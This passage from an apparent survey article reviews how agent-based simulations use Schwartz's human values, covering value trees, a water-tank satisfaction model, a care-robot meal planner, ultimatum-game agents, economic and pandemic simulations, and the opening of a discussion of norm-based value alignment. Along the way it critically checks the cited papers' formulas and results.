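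*Agent Decision Making Using Argumentation About Actions*, by Atkinson, Bench-Capon and McBurney, applies this method to belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents. A BDI agent stores beliefs about the world, desires for how things should be, and intentions, which are the actions it has committed to. The paper adds numbers from −1 to 1 for how far satisfying a desire promotes or demotes a value. The agent constructs an argument for each possible action and looks for objections, such as a side effect that demotes another value. Its ranking of values determines which objections succeed, and actions whose arguments withstand the objections can become intentions.

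Two house buyers may both value fun, but one may look for a central location and the other for nature nearby. *Arguing About Preferences And Decisions*, by van der Weide, Dignum and colleagues, breaks an abstract value into more concrete ones until it reaches something a buyer can check, such as the neighbourhood. The buyers can then argue about whether a central location is fun. *The Value of Values* (Atkinson and Wyner, 2013) reports that van der Weide's doctoral thesis describes values by five features, which match Schwartz's.

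Simulation builders also wanted agents whose needs change over time. In a simulation of smoking in public places, agents had drives representing their internal needs and used values to prioritise these drives. In later models, each value has its own level of satisfaction, which changes over time.

### The steps that later models share

A modeller might want an agent to represent Anna, the accountant who found a wrong figure in a colleague's report. The modeller picks the values that matter in this setting, perhaps benevolence, conformity and universalism, and gives each a number for its importance.

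The next step is to build a *value tree*, a diagram that links an abstract value through more concrete ones to the actions that serve it. Benevolence might link to "spare people embarrassment", and that to speaking to the colleague privately. Conformity might link to "follow the firm's rules", and that to telling the manager. Universalism might link through "protect the client" to either action.

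The program also tracks value satisfaction, or how far the agent's recent actions have served each value. A value can be very important to an agent and currently well satisfied. When the agent must act, a rule for resolving conflicts uses both importance and satisfaction to select one or more actions. If several remain, the agent can choose between them using its goals or its group's norms. The chosen action then changes the satisfaction levels, which affects the next decision.

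Schwartz's theory provides the list of values and the idea of ranking them, and surveys could provide the importance scores. The modeller creates the value tree, the changing satisfaction levels and the conflict rule.

### Turning the circle into two conditions

Heidari, Jensen and Dignum (2018) set out one of the fullest versions of these steps in *Simulations with Values* and also try to include the circle. They number the ten values in order around it and give each value V an importance τ(V) from 0 to 100. A value with an importance of 0 has no effect.

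Their first condition keeps neighbouring values close in importance. If two values are *d* steps apart on the circle, then

|τ(Vᵢ) − τ(Vⱼ)| ≤ *c* × *d*,

where *c* is a constant that the modeller chooses. Heidari and colleagues prefer 20, which lets neighbours differ by at most 20 points and values two steps apart by at most 40. Opposite values are five steps apart, so they may differ by 100, which is no restriction at all.

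The second condition deals with opposite values. If both are in use, their importance must satisfy

100 − *c*/2 ≤ τ(Vᵢ) + τ(Vⱼ) ≤ 100 + *c*/2.

With *c* at 20, the importances of the two values in a pair must add up to between 90 and 110. If the modeller leaves out one value, the other must be important enough to affect behaviour, with 50 as the cut-off. Heidari and colleagues would drop this last requirement for agents that decide by values alone.

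In one of the two simulations, Power has an importance of 80, Universalism 30, and Self-direction and Tradition 50 each. The importances of Power and Universalism differ by 50, which is within the limit of 100 under the first condition. They add up to 110, the upper limit under the second condition.

Once the modeller has set the importance of Power and Self-direction, the conditions from the circle determine the importance of Universalism. With Power at 80, the second condition allows Universalism to be at most 30. Self-direction is next to Universalism on the circle and has an importance of 50, so the first condition requires Universalism to be at least 30. In the other simulation, Power is 20, and the same conditions require Universalism to be exactly 70.

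However, the first condition, read literally, rules out both simulations, because it covers all ten values and the six unused ones have an importance of 0. For example, Security is next to Power, so an importance of 0 for Security would limit Power to 20. The settings are possible only if the condition applies to the values in use, which is probably what Heidari and colleagues intended.

Heidari and colleagues also alter Schwartz's circle slightly by giving tradition and conformity a position each instead of a shared wedge, which creates five pairs of opposites. They assume equal distances between neighbouring values but let modellers change them, which is sensible because Schwartz cautioned that the real distances may be unequal.

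### The water tank

Once the simulation starts, each value has a "water tank" whose level λ, from 0 to 100, represents how satisfied the value is. The idea comes from a simulation of overcrowding by Dietrich Dörner and colleagues, not from Schwartz. Every tank loses 5 points per time step, and an action that serves the value adds

(100 − τ) × σ,

where σ is larger for actions with more impact. The tanks of important values therefore fill more slowly, and the agent has to serve these values more often. The priority of a value is

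ρ = −((λ − τ)/τ) × 100,

which is the percentage by which the tank's level falls short of the value's importance. A tank at 40 has a priority of 50 if the value's importance is 80, but only 20 if its importance is 50. Priority is negative when the level is higher than the importance.

For example, an agent has an importance of 70 for Universalism and 20 for Power. Both tanks start at 50, and the agent decides only whether to donate money to the village council. Donating serves Universalism, keeping the money serves Power, and σ is 0.2 for both.

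| Step | Universalism: level | Universalism: priority | Power: level | Power: priority | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 29 | 50 | −150 | Donate |
| 6 | 56 | 20 | 20 | 0 | Donate |
| 7 | 57 | 19 | 15 | 25 | Keep the money |
| 8 | 52 | 26 | 26 | −30 | Donate |

The agent donates seven times before it keeps its money once, which is the behaviour Heidari and colleagues want. In their example, a charity worker does more for Universalism and a chief executive does more for Power, but both need to satisfy each value from time to time.

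A value can also be impossible to satisfy if its importance is too high. At an importance of 70, each donation adds 6 points, one more than the tank loses per step. At 75, a donation only offsets the loss. At 80, it adds 4 points, so the level falls even if the agent donates at every step. At 100, no action adds anything, however large σ is.

An empty tank also always has a priority of 100, whether the value's importance is 5 or 95. An agent with few opportunities to serve any of its values could therefore end up giving them all the same priority. A modeller who wants more important values to keep a higher priority in such conditions would need a different formula.

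The paper's selection rule is wrong as printed. It picks the value with the smallest ρ, but according to the text, agents should fill the tank with the highest priority first. If programmers copy the printed rule, the agent in the table will always choose Power, whose tank is already too full, and never donate. The rule needs a maximum instead of a minimum. The printed formula for finding opposites also fails for achievement, because it gives value number 0, which does not exist.

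After choosing a value, the agent keeps only the actions that serve it, and can then use goals, norms or other motives to choose among those actions. If two values have nearly equal priority, the agent keeps the actions that serve either one.

### The fishery village

Heidari and colleagues tested the framework in a simulated fishing village. Adults choose a job once a month. At each of the month's four steps, they can also donate to the council and organise or attend events. The council divides taxes and donations among the school, the factory and care services. Agents without a home may leave the village if they are unhappy, meaning that at least half of their values are below the threshold.

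The job tree links Universalism to caring for the weak, social justice and unity with nature, so an agent can serve it by working as a fisher, a captain or a carer for the elderly. Tradition is easy to satisfy because unemployment and most jobs in the village serve it.

When Universalism was at 70 and Power at 20, the village almost always had as many fishers as it could, and agents satisfied Universalism partly by donating. The large catch kept the factory busy, and workers moved back and forth between the factory and a company outside the village. When Power was at 80 and Universalism at 30, agents held as many commercial events as the rules allowed. With fewer fishers, the factory had less work, so more people worked outside the village than in the factory.

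The shift to outside work doesn't follow directly from the agents' values. Factory work serves Tradition and outside work serves Self-direction, and both values had an importance of 50 in both simulations. The shift arose because fewer fishers meant fewer factory jobs. A modeller who considered one villager at a time could easily miss this effect.

The number of fishers is much weaker evidence for the framework because it depends on how the modellers drew the tree. Heidari and colleagues suggest that a valid model should reproduce relations such as less harm to the environment when Universalism is high. In their village, high Universalism leads to more fishing, though this does not necessarily mean overfishing. Another modeller might assume that people who care about nature avoid fishing, and a tree built on that assumption would probably produce fewer fishers from the same values.

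Schwartz's circle of values has no effect once the village simulation is running, because serving one value never lowers the tank of its opposite. The value trees also allow one job to serve opposite values. Being a captain can satisfy Power or Universalism, although Schwartz claims that people do not pursue competing values in a single act. The framework avoids this problem by filling only the tank of the value for which the agent chose the job. An agent that becomes a captain for the sake of nature fills its Universalism tank but not its Power tank, even though the job brings authority.

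### A robot chooses a meal

*No Pizza for You* (Cranefield, Winikoff and colleagues, 2017) uses values to guide whole plans. Its example is a care robot that orders and serves a meal to an elderly person. The robot is a BDI agent whose options form a *goal-plan tree*. It can achieve a goal through any one of the plans below that goal, but a plan succeeds only if the robot achieves all of the plan's sub-goals. To feed the person, the robot has to choose a meal, prepare it and serve it.

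The value tree starts with the robot's main value, supporting its user. The next level contains three of Schwartz's four higher-order values, the user's self-enhancement, conservation and self-transcendence. These lead to four concrete values: health, wealth, sustainability and the user's desire for a particular meal. Each concrete value leads to a goal, such as serving a healthy meal.

Each value v has a target T(v) and a current state S(v), which falls over time if nothing serves it. The robot looks for the plan with the lowest total of

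sal(v, g) × (max{T(v) − S(v), 0})²

over all four values. Here sal(v, g) is the value's *salience*, or how much it matters for the goal g, which resembles Schwartz's idea of relevance. A value above its target adds nothing. Squaring the shortfalls gives priority to neglected values: reducing a shortfall from 80 to 70 lowers the total by 1,500, while reducing one from 20 to 10 lowers it by only 300.

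The program compares complete plans before the robot acts, because a later step may affect a value as much as the first choice does. For example, walking to the local restaurant to fetch a pizza is healthier than driving. The robot walks if the weather is good, which has a probability of 50%. Walking adds 4 points to health and eating the pizza subtracts 5, so the expected change in health is −3. A standard solver found the best plan in less than a quarter of a second.

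In the main example, all four values have a target of 100 and are equally salient. The current states are 110 for desire, 50 for health, 80 for wealth and 20 for sustainability. The table shows how each meal changes these states and the total of the squared shortfalls afterwards, where a lower total is better.

| Meal | Desire | Health | Wealth | Sustainability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
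| Frozen meal | +10 | +10 | −7 | +15 | 6,554 |
| Toast | +5 | −10 | −1 | +20 | 7,641 |
| Local pizza | +20 | −3 | −20 | +8.5 | 9,521 |
| Pizza from a multinational chain | +20 | −5 | −10 | −5 | 11,150 |

For the frozen meal, the new states are 120, 60, 73 and 35. The shortfalls are 0, 40, 27 and 65, and their squares add up to 6,554. For the local pizza, the shortfalls are 0, 53, 40 and 71.5, and their squares add up to about 9,521.

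Cranefield and colleagues report that the solver chose the local pizza. By their own formula, however, the frozen meal is better, and the pizza scores worse than the starting position, which totals 9,300. Different saliences can't change the order of the two meals, because the frozen meal leaves health, wealth and sustainability all closer to their targets, and desire is above its target with either meal. The formula, the numbers or the reported choice must therefore contain a mistake.

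Another reported result is doubtful. Cranefield and colleagues write that the chain's pizza becomes the best choice if wealth is somewhat more important than the other values and sustainability does not matter. But this pizza costs 10 points of wealth and the frozen meal only 7, so giving wealth more weight favours the frozen meal.

Squared shortfalls may still be a reasonable rule despite these problems. The frozen meal is a sensible choice for someone who is short on health and sustainability and has already satisfied their wish for a treat. But we can't tell from the example whether the program applies the formula correctly.

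Schwartz's circle has little influence on the robot's decisions. Cranefield and colleagues require that conflicting values not both be important at the same time, but the optimisation does not enforce this, so the programmer has to choose suitable numbers. In the main example, all four values have the same target and salience, although the tree includes both self-enhancement and self-transcendence, which are opposites on the circle.

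### Weights, thresholds and shortfalls

A simpler rule is the *weighted sum*, which multiplies each change by the importance of the value and adds the results. With equal weights, the frozen meal scores 28, toast 14, the local pizza 5.5 and the chain's pizza 0. The local pizza scores highest if desire has more than 3.25 times the weight of each other value. The agent would then choose it every day, however much pizza the user had already eaten, because the weighted sum does not include satisfaction.

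A threshold rule such as the water tank starts with the value furthest below its threshold, which in the meal example is sustainability. Three of the four meals improve sustainability, and toast improves it most, so a robot that picked the largest improvement would serve toast. Toast would lower the user's health from 50 to 40, but the rule doesn't account for this because it uses only one value at a time.

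The squared-shortfall rule avoids both problems because it accounts for what the user has already had and for the harm a meal does to other values. However, the modeller has to decide how much every action changes every value, on scales that make 10 points of health comparable with 10 points of wealth. Value-based argumentation needs only a ranking of the values, but it cannot allow a small sacrifice of a more important value for a great benefit to a less important one.

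The weighted sum is the closest of these rules to what Schwartz describes, provided that the weights reflect both importance and relevance. His theory does not say that a value becomes less urgent after someone acts on it. Such a decline is plausible for hedonism, since a person who has just had a good dinner may be happy to go back to work, but it is much less plausible for honesty. If Anna's honesty worked like a water tank, a week of accurate reports would make her less inclined to correct the wrong figure. A modeller could make some values less urgent once they are satisfied and keep others constant, but neither Heidari and colleagues nor Cranefield and colleagues make this distinction.

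The rules also differ in how often an agent consults its values. Heidari and colleagues accept that people usually consider their values explicitly only in major decisions, such as changing jobs, while goals and norms govern everyday behaviour. Yet their villagers consult their values about donations 48 times a year. A more realistic villager might decide once to donate regularly and then continue out of habit.

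### A tendency becomes a rule

The two conditions for the circle require every agent to follow what is only a tendency across many people. With *c* at 20, for example, no agent can have an importance of 80 for both achievement and benevolence, because the two would add up to 160.

Suppose that the importance of achievement and the importance of benevolence each average 50 in a population, with a standard deviation of 15 and a correlation of −0.3. These numbers are invented to represent a moderate opposition. The sum of the two has a standard deviation of about 18, and only about 43% of people have a sum between 90 and 110. If all five pairs of opposites had this distribution and were independent of each other, fewer than two people in a hundred would have a sum in that range for every pair.

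A modeller who applied the condition to survey respondents would therefore have to discard or alter most of them. It is better to give each agent the priorities of a real respondent. The population will then show whatever opposition exists across the respondents as a whole, and agents with unusual priorities can keep them. The conditions are more useful when a modeller has no data and wants to avoid completely arbitrary priorities. Even then, a larger *c* would be safer, since it loosens both conditions.

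The value trees are harder to replace with data. Heidari and colleagues complain that researchers have translated Schwartz's values into concrete ones according to their own taste. Their framework gives every tree the same form, but the content of each tree is still a matter of judgement. They accept that people may draw different trees. For example, one agent may buy an electric car to help the environment, while another may take the bus because it thinks the batteries do too much damage. A modeller could ask people in a real fishing village why they fish, and use the answers to give agents different trees.

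Researchers can at least make these judgements easy to inspect. In *CAVA*, McKinlay, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026) build on van der Weide's work and separate abstract values from the observable features that stand for them. In their example, a garden sprinkler has to balance "functioning" (keeping the garden watered) against "conservation" (saving water, unrelated to Schwartz's conservation values). Functioning comes first by default, so the sprinkler turns on.

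A *context* in this framework is a set of conditions that can add or remove values, features and priorities. For example, a designer could add a drought context that puts saving water first. More specific contexts override more general ones. The program can show which features and values led to its choice. McKinlay and colleagues adopt Schwartz's definition of values, but the sprinkler example uses neither his ten values nor the circle he arranges them in.

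Changing the priorities themselves departs from Schwartz's theory, in which a situation can activate a value without making it more important to the person. Cranefield and colleagues keep activation and importance separate by letting a value's salience vary from goal to goal while its target stays constant. If a modeller stores both as one number, an agent that saves water only during a drought will seem to have changed its values, even though only its situation has changed.

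## What have simulations with Schwartz values found?

*The Value of Values and Norms in Social Simulation* (Mercuur, Dignum and Jonker, 2019) compared agents that weigh their values with people who had played the same bargaining game. The comparison tested how closely the agents' behaviour matched people's, since agents that weigh their values by a sensible rule may not behave realistically. Other modellers have applied Schwartz's values to practical questions, such as how people respond to a pandemic, where this kind of comparison is harder to make.

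### The ultimatum game

In the ultimatum game, two players divide a sum of money, in this case 1,000 units. The proposer demands part of it, and the responder accepts or rejects the split. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. Someone who cared only about money would accept any positive offer, but people have rejected offers as high as 40% of the sum.

Mercuur and colleagues obtained 5,950 demands and replies from five earlier experiments. On average, an experiment had 16 proposers and 16 responders, who stayed anonymous, kept their roles and met a different partner each round. They then had four kinds of agent population play under similar conditions.

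*Value agents* have two values, wealth and fairness, which Mercuur and colleagues treat as specific values under Schwartz's ten basic ones. They made an educated guess that the other values matter less in this game. Each agent gets a number D, drawn at random from a bell curve, that sets how much more it values wealth than fairness. The importance of wealth is 1 + D/2 and the importance of fairness is 1 − D/2, so an agent that gives more weight to one gives less to the other.

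If an agent ends up with a share *x* of the money, its satisfaction of wealth is *x*. Its satisfaction of fairness is 1 for an equal split and falls steadily to 0 as *x* approaches 0 or 1. The agent combines them as

utility = − (importance of wealth)/(satisfaction of wealth + *k*) − (importance of fairness)/(satisfaction of fairness + *k*),

where *k* is a constant that presumably keeps the program from dividing by zero. A proposer demands the share with the highest utility. A responder compares the offer with a rejection, which counts as perfectly fair but brings no wealth.

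If *k* is close to zero, an agent that considers wealth and fairness equally important demands about 586. One that considers wealth three times as important as fairness demands about 710, and one that considers fairness at least twice as important as wealth demands exactly 500.

Mercuur and colleagues also tried a weighted sum, the rule closest to Schwartz's description of how values guide action. Under that rule, an agent demands everything if it values wealth more than twice as much as fairness, and exactly half if it values wealth less than that. Human demands vary much more smoothly. The division formula matches them better because an agent loses a lot of utility if either value is almost unsatisfied, which makes compromises attractive.

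*Learning agents* care only about money. Each one chooses from 11 amounts between 0 and 1,000, either as its demand or as the highest demand it will accept. All the amounts are equally likely at first, and the agent then chooses an amount more often the more money it has earned from it. *Norm agents* do what they think others expect. A norm responder rejects any demand above the average of those it has seen. A norm proposer aims for the midpoint between the lowest demand it has seen rejected and the highest it has seen accepted. In *mixed populations*, some agents always follow their values and the rest always follow norms.

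### The first round

Mercuur and colleagues let the agents practise until their behaviour settled, because people presumably bring habits from everyday bargaining to the first round of an experiment. Practice took about 500 rounds for learning agents and 15 for norm agents. Value agents do not learn, so they needed no practice.

| Players | Average demand | Standard deviation of demands | Demands accepted |
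|---|---|---|---|
| People | 562 | 129 | 81% |
| Value agents | 561 | 104 | 82% |
| Learning agents | 551 | 259 | 60% |
| Norm agents | 494 | 178 | 50% |

For people, the 95% confidence intervals are 547 to 576 for the average demand and 76% to 85% for the acceptance rate. The value agents' results fall within both intervals. The learning agents make realistic demands on average, but only because responders reject so many of those demands. If responders accepted four demands out of five, as people do, these proposers would learn to ask for more.

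The norm agents' acceptance rate follows almost directly from their rule, because a responder that rejects every demand above the average will reject about half of all demands. Changing the norm agents' initial demands could raise their average demand to the human level, but their acceptance rate always settled near 50% or 100%.

A mixed population could match the human demands when up to half its agents followed norms, because the norm agents picked up realistic demands from the value agents. It matched both the demands and the acceptance rate only when it had very few norm agents.

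### Ten rounds

In ten-round experiments, people's demands rise slightly, and their acceptance rate dips and then recovers. Value agents cannot reproduce these changes because they behave the same way in every round.

Mercuur and colleagues set the other agents' first round to match the human data and observed the later rounds. The norm agents' demands stayed within the human confidence interval in almost every round, but their acceptance rate dropped at once to about half. The learning agents did not match the human averages, though some of their rises and falls resembled those of people.

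No mix of value and norm agents fully matched the human data. With about 10 norm agents among the 32 players, most of the averages fell within the human intervals, but acceptance did not recover late on as it did among humans. Proposers behaved most like humans when a large majority of agents were norm agents, and responders did so when a large majority were value agents. Mercuur and colleagues warn against concluding that real proposers follow norms and real responders follow values, because demands and acceptance rates affect each other within a run. They suggest testing agents that sometimes use norms and sometimes values.

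They also conclude that values keep behaviour stable while norms let it change. This is true of their agents, but it follows from the design, which let the norm agents learn but not the value agents. Their finding that people might need both values and norms is more useful, because the mixed population could have failed in both settings.

### How much does the match prove?

The value agents' close match in the first round is weaker evidence than it seems. Mercuur and colleagues tried about 80,000 combinations of the mean and standard deviation of D and kept the one that came closest to the average human demand and acceptance rate. A good fit is not very surprising when two numbers can be adjusted to match two averages. The spread of demands is a partial check, and the agents' demands varied somewhat less than people's.

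The learning agents' failure is more informative because they also had an adjustable number, which set their initial learning speed, and no setting brought both averages close to the human ones. This counts against one simple account of learning from money, although Mercuur and colleagues tested only one version of it and recommend trying others.

The best-fitting population is also odd. D has a mean of −0.55 and a standard deviation of 1.14, so the average agent cares more about fairness than wealth. If D follows this bell curve exactly, about one agent in ten has an importance of wealth below zero. Such an agent would rather have no money, so it rejects even an equal split. These agents would account for more than half of all the value agents' rejections, whereas a human who rejects an offer is more likely to be objecting to unfairness. The demands also do not form a bell curve, because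 the formula makes about half of the agents demand exactly 500 and none demand less.

The model uses little of Schwartz's theory. It takes two specific values, wealth and fairness, and assumes that they are perfectly opposed, whereas the theory predicts only a tendency. The model doesn't need even that opposition, because an agent's choices depend only on the ratio between the importance of wealth and the importance of fairness. A population in which the two were unrelated could behave in exactly the same way if it had the same mix of ratios.

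Nobody had measured the players' values. Mercuur and colleagues suggest checking the fitted numbers against data on how values are distributed. A stronger test would be to give players a values questionnaire first, set each agent's priorities from one player's answers, and see whether the agent predicts that player's choices.

### Agents built from survey answers

In *A Matter of Values*, Czupryna and Schaff (2024) wanted to explain how people's values affect their own earnings and their country's output. They took their agents' priorities from questionnaire data in the ninth round of the European Social Survey (ESS).

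The survey round included 47,086 people. The researchers kept those over 17 who had a job, lived mainly on their pay and had answered the relevant questions, which left 22,125 people in 26 countries. For each person, they combined the centred scores for the ten values into the four higher-order values, with hedonism counting half as much as the other values in its group. They then applied survey weights to make the sample reflect each population's age, gender and education.

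In the model, agents divide their working time among several economic activities. Values affect output through agents' inclination to manage others, their willingness to change occupation, and their skills, which the modellers measure by education. Management matters because, in the survey data, people in charge of more than ten others earned on average 57% more than other workers but worked only about 12% longer.

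In the survey data, openness to change goes with higher output for both individuals and countries, and conservation with lower output for both. Self-enhancement goes with higher pay for the individual but lower output for the country, and self-transcendence shows the reverse. Adding up individuals would therefore give the wrong result for countries on two of the four higher-order values, which is a good reason to simulate how people interact. Czupryna and Schaff suggest that differences in management, willingness to change and skills may explain the pattern.

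They calibrated the model on the relations between values and pay across individuals, then checked its results against the relations across countries. Because they kept the two separate, the simulated countries could have turned out unlike the real ones, which makes this a fairer test than the first round of the ultimatum game. But both sets of relations come from the same survey, and 26 countries is a small sample. Prosperity may also change people's values, as Inglehart argued, in which case a model where values affect output but output doesn't affect values could fit the data for the wrong reason.

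The agents in this model have the value priorities of real respondents, so the circular structure comes from the data. Because the values are correlated, Czupryna and Schaff analysed each higher-order value separately when they estimated how values relate to being a manager. If a modeller adds up these separate effects, a single difference between two people may be counted twice, once as high openness and again as low conservation.

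*Values and economic performance across European welfare state regimes* (Growiec, Czupryna and Growiec, 2024) examines similar links without a simulation, using ESS data from 28 countries. It considers direct effects of values and indirect effects through trust, social networks, managerial skills and working hours. Modellers can take mechanisms from such a study, but it would not be an independent test of agents built from the same survey.

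### A second economic model

Czupryna, Growiec and colleagues (2024), in *Schwartz Human Values and the Economic Performance*, simulated how the mix of values in a community affects its public goods, private goods and leisure time. According to Melnyk and colleagues, Czupryna's team calibrated the model with the ESS and behavioural experiments.

In their results, giving more importance to self-enhancement and conservation increases working time in the public sector and the return on public goods, and reduces both for the private sector. Openness to change and self-transcendence have the opposite effect. This result does more than restate the definitions of the values, which might lead one to expect people who care about everyone's welfare to do more for the public. It still depends on how the modellers linked values to working time.

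The two groups of values form two halves of the circle. They nearly match Schwartz's distinction between values that help people cope with anxiety and values of growth, except that hedonism is in the opposite group. In both oppositions, the opposed groups have opposite effects, as one would expect from the circle. However, the agents could produce this result with only a list of values and an effect for each group.

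It would be risky to draw policy advice from either economic model. In one, self-enhancement raises the return on public goods, and in the other it goes with lower national output. The models measure different things, so these results are compatible, but they show how much whether a value looks beneficial depends on the chosen measure. Czupryna and colleagues say their model is meant to provide an analogy, a more modest aim than predicting what a real economy will do.

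### Values and pandemic rules

Governments tightened and relaxed their rules many times during the COVID-19 pandemic, and surveys in France and Poland suggest that people's values shifted too. In *Examining the Interplay Between National Strategies and Value Change* (2024), Ale Ebrahim Dehkordi, Melnyk and colleagues used a simulation to study whether the change in values drives the change in rules.

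The agents are 100 unnamed countries, each with scores for openness to change and conservation that always add up to 1. Every two weeks, a country compares its infections, unemployment and civil liberties with what it will tolerate. If it is dissatisfied, it changes its measures and, after a waiting period, its values. It may choose new measures by copying a country with similar values or by using a program trained on the records of real governments. In some scenarios it may also make a random change, and in others it may respond directly to its case numbers.

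Across 10,800 runs, stricter measures were associated with lower openness. The correlation between average strictness and total openness over time was −0.99 in the scenarios with random changes and −0.72 in those where countries responded to case numbers. The modellers suggest that open countries adjust their values more often and so are less often dissatisfied, while conservative countries adjust rarely and then need stricter measures. They do not conclude that openness makes governments lenient, because they had kept values out of the choice of measures.

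A simpler explanation for much of the correlation is that strictness and openness drift steadily in opposite directions, which would produce a strong negative correlation even if neither affected the other. Strictness tends to rise because every country starts with no measures and a random change can only switch a measure on. Openness should fall, averaged over the settings the modellers tried, because dissatisfied open countries become less open, and they change sooner and can change further than dissatisfied conservative countries, which become more open. The correlation was weaker in the scenarios where measures could lapse over time, which fits this explanation.

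The two processes are also less separate than the modellers intended. When a country's values change, so does the amount of unemployment and lost freedom it will tolerate, which affects when it next changes its measures.

Some of the assumptions about values are doubtful as well. The French and Polish surveys found that people gave more importance to conservation and less to openness during the outbreak. In the model, only countries that start open move in this direction. Ale Ebrahim Dehkordi and colleagues call their account of value change very simplistic. Melnyk and colleagues list the ESS as the model's source for calibrating values, but each country's openness is a random number between 0 and 1, so no agent has the values of an actual country.

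The modellers tested the program that learned from government records. On records it had not seen, it correctly predicted the level of each type of measure in 69% to 81% of cases. This program uses the date, the region and the number of infections, so its accuracy is not evidence for or against the part of the model that deals with values. The model needs only one opposition from Schwartz's circle, which it again treats as perfect, and does not need any of the ten basic values separately.

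### Who follows the rules?

Other pandemic models simulate whether individuals comply. In *The Role of Values in Pandemic Management*, Wildman, Hodulik and Shults (2024) added values related to political ideology to an existing simulation, The Artificial Organization, which they describe as strongly validated. They let these values spread among the agents and compared runs with and without the values. They found that the values influenced the course of the simulated pandemic.

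The modellers made compliance depend on values, so some influence was to be expected. The effect could have been smaller, though, because a few people who refuse to comply might make little difference to how a disease spreads. The validation of the original simulation doesn't cover the new part, and Melnyk and colleagues list no empirical data behind the values. Wildman and colleagues left the comparison with real pandemic data to a later paper. They suggest that health messages might work better if they appealed to people's values. This is a reasonable idea to test, but the simulation can't establish it. Political ideology is not one of Schwartz's ten values, so any list of values that separated the political camps could have served the same purpose.

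In *How Culture Influences Individual Behavior During a Pandemic*, simulated people complied least in cultures marked as individualist, progressive and egalitarian. The modellers limit this finding to their simulated environment and say culture might be an important reason why infections differ between populations. ASSOCC, a COVID-19 model that Dignum presented in 2021, also includes values and culture, and relates them to how governments manage the crisis.

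Researchers could test such models against survey data. *The psychology of pandemic policy support* (2024) analysed the answers of 34,356 Europeans and compared people's own values with those of their society. Support for restrictions was higher among people who valued self-direction much more or much less than their society did, and among people who valued power less than their society did. Whether people matched their society on stimulation and achievement made little difference to their support.

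A simulation in which each agent consults only its own values could not reproduce this pattern. The modeller would have to let agents compare themselves with those around them, which is easy in an agent-based model. The test would still be incomplete, because the survey measured support for restrictions and people do not always obey rules they support.

### Refugees and smokers

The models discussed so far use values to explain what agents do. *A Value Sensitive Agent Based Simulation of the Refugee Crisis* (Wozny, 2018) describes an early version of a simulation of how the Netherlands receives refugees. Its agents use Schwartz's values to make decisions, and the simulation also uses these values to measure refugees' wellbeing.

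This has a practical advantage, because a refugee who has food and shelter but no say in where to live can score well on security and badly on self-direction. A drawback is that a high score means only that the refugee's values are satisfied according to the model, and a real refugee in the same position might still be unhappy. Checking this would require a separate measure of wellbeing, such as interviews or health records.

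Gore, Wozny and colleagues (2019) used the model in *A value sensitive ABM of the refugee crisis in the Netherlands* to look for policies that avoid catastrophic outcomes and policies that achieve the best ones. Avoiding catastrophe required a fairly simple set of conditions, but these were not enough to produce the best outcomes. The conditions that maximised one of the best outcomes also made another worse.

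The first finding could have come out otherwise, since the policies that prevent disaster might also have been the best overall. The second is less surprising, because when two goals compete for the same money or staff, a policy that maximizes one will usually reduce the other. This would happen even if the corresponding values were neighbours on Schwartz's circle, so the trade-off is not evidence that the circle matters.

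In *Agent-based modelling of values*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Gore and colleagues (2020) added a measure of public opinion about how the authorities handle the refugees. They put the model on an interactive website, where officials and aid organisations can try out different priorities and see the effects. This can be helpful even if the model's numerical predictions are wrong, because an official may notice a conflict between two aims that nobody had discussed. The model would need much more validation before anyone used it to decide how many beds to provide.

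*No Smoking Here* by Dechesne, Di Tosto and colleagues (2012) uses a simulation to examine values, norms and culture in connection with smoking bans. Mercuur and colleagues count it among the studies that worked out how to build agents with values and norms, before anyone compared such agents with data on human behaviour. It is therefore better evidence that modellers can represent a conflict between a law and people's values than evidence of how real smokers respond to a ban.

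### How to test whether the circle matters

A model can include Schwartz's circle of values without the circle affecting the results. Heidari and colleagues imposed it on their simulated villagers' priorities before the simulation began, and Czupryna and Schaff took it from survey responses. Both models might have produced the same results with ten unrelated values.

A modeller whose agents come from survey data could test whether the relations between values affect the results by running the simulation twice. In the first run, each agent holds one respondent's complete set of scores. For the second, the modeller redistributes the scores for each value at random among the agents. Every value keeps its average and spread, but agents who care a lot about power no longer tend to care less about universalism. If the results stay the same, they come entirely from the list of values and their average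 importance.

In many models, shuffling the scores would hardly change the average but would change the extremes. Suppose an agent's willingness to cooperate is its universalism score minus its power score, and each score has a standard deviation of 1. If the two scores have a correlation of −0.3, willingness has a standard deviation of about 1.61. Shuffling brings the correlation close to zero and lowers the standard deviation of willingness to about 1.41. The original population therefore contains more very cooperative and very uncooperative agents. This would matter in a simulation where a few determined people can start a protest or ruin a shared resource, but much less in one that only adds up everyone's working hours.

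Another kind of shuffling tests whether the values themselves matter. The modeller keeps each set of value scores intact but gives it to a different agent, so that values are no longer correlated with education or income. If the results of an economic simulation barely change, education or income may be producing the effects that seemed to come from values.

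## How are the values used to align systems of many agents?

Social simulations use values to explain what people do, while work on value alignment treats values as a standard that a system should meet. If simulated villagers ruin their fishery because they care too much about power, the simulation may be a success, since real people sometimes do this. If a company builds a system of software agents to manage a fishery and they ruin it for the same reason, the system has failed, however realistic its agents are.

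### Values in the agents or in the rules

In *A Playground for the Value Alignment Problem*, Perello-Moragues and Noriega (2019) distinguish giving values to individual agents from building them into the social system in which the agents act. They propose studying both through simulations of policy-making, because policy-makers pursue one set of values while the people affected act on theirs. In one example, a policy-maker who values innovation offers subsidies to spread new practices among farmers who want profit. The farmers can respond to the subsidies without caring about innovation.

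A designer often has to rely on rules. Montes and Sierra (2022) point out in *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems* that whoever runs a platform may not have built the agents that use it, and so cannot choose how those agents reason. The owner can still set taxes, fines and permissions. But rules only help with behaviour that someone foresaw and can detect, whereas an agent with suitable values might also act well where no rule applies.

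### A value as a preference over states

*Value alignment* (Sierra, Osman and colleagues, 2021) gives the most developed formal account of aligned rules. It describes the world as a set of states, with actions that lead from one state to another. For each value, an agent has a preference between −1 and 1 for every such step. A positive number means the new state is better than the old one by that value's standard.

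A norm in this account is a rule that changes what actions lead to. Under a 20% income tax, for example, receiving a salary adds only 80% of it to a person's money. A *path* is a sequence of steps that can occur under the norm. The norm's alignment with a value is

alignment = (sum of the preferences for every step on every path) / (total number of steps).

This is the average gain per step. If it is positive, the world tends to improve by the standard of that value.

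In a small invented example, Rosa has 60 coins and Ivan has 30. This month Rosa earns 60, and Ivan either finds work and also earns 60, or earns nothing. Sierra and colleagues offer several definitions of equality, one of which measures the gap between two people's holdings *x* and *y* as a fraction of the larger holding:

gap = |*x* − *y*| / max(*x*, *y*).

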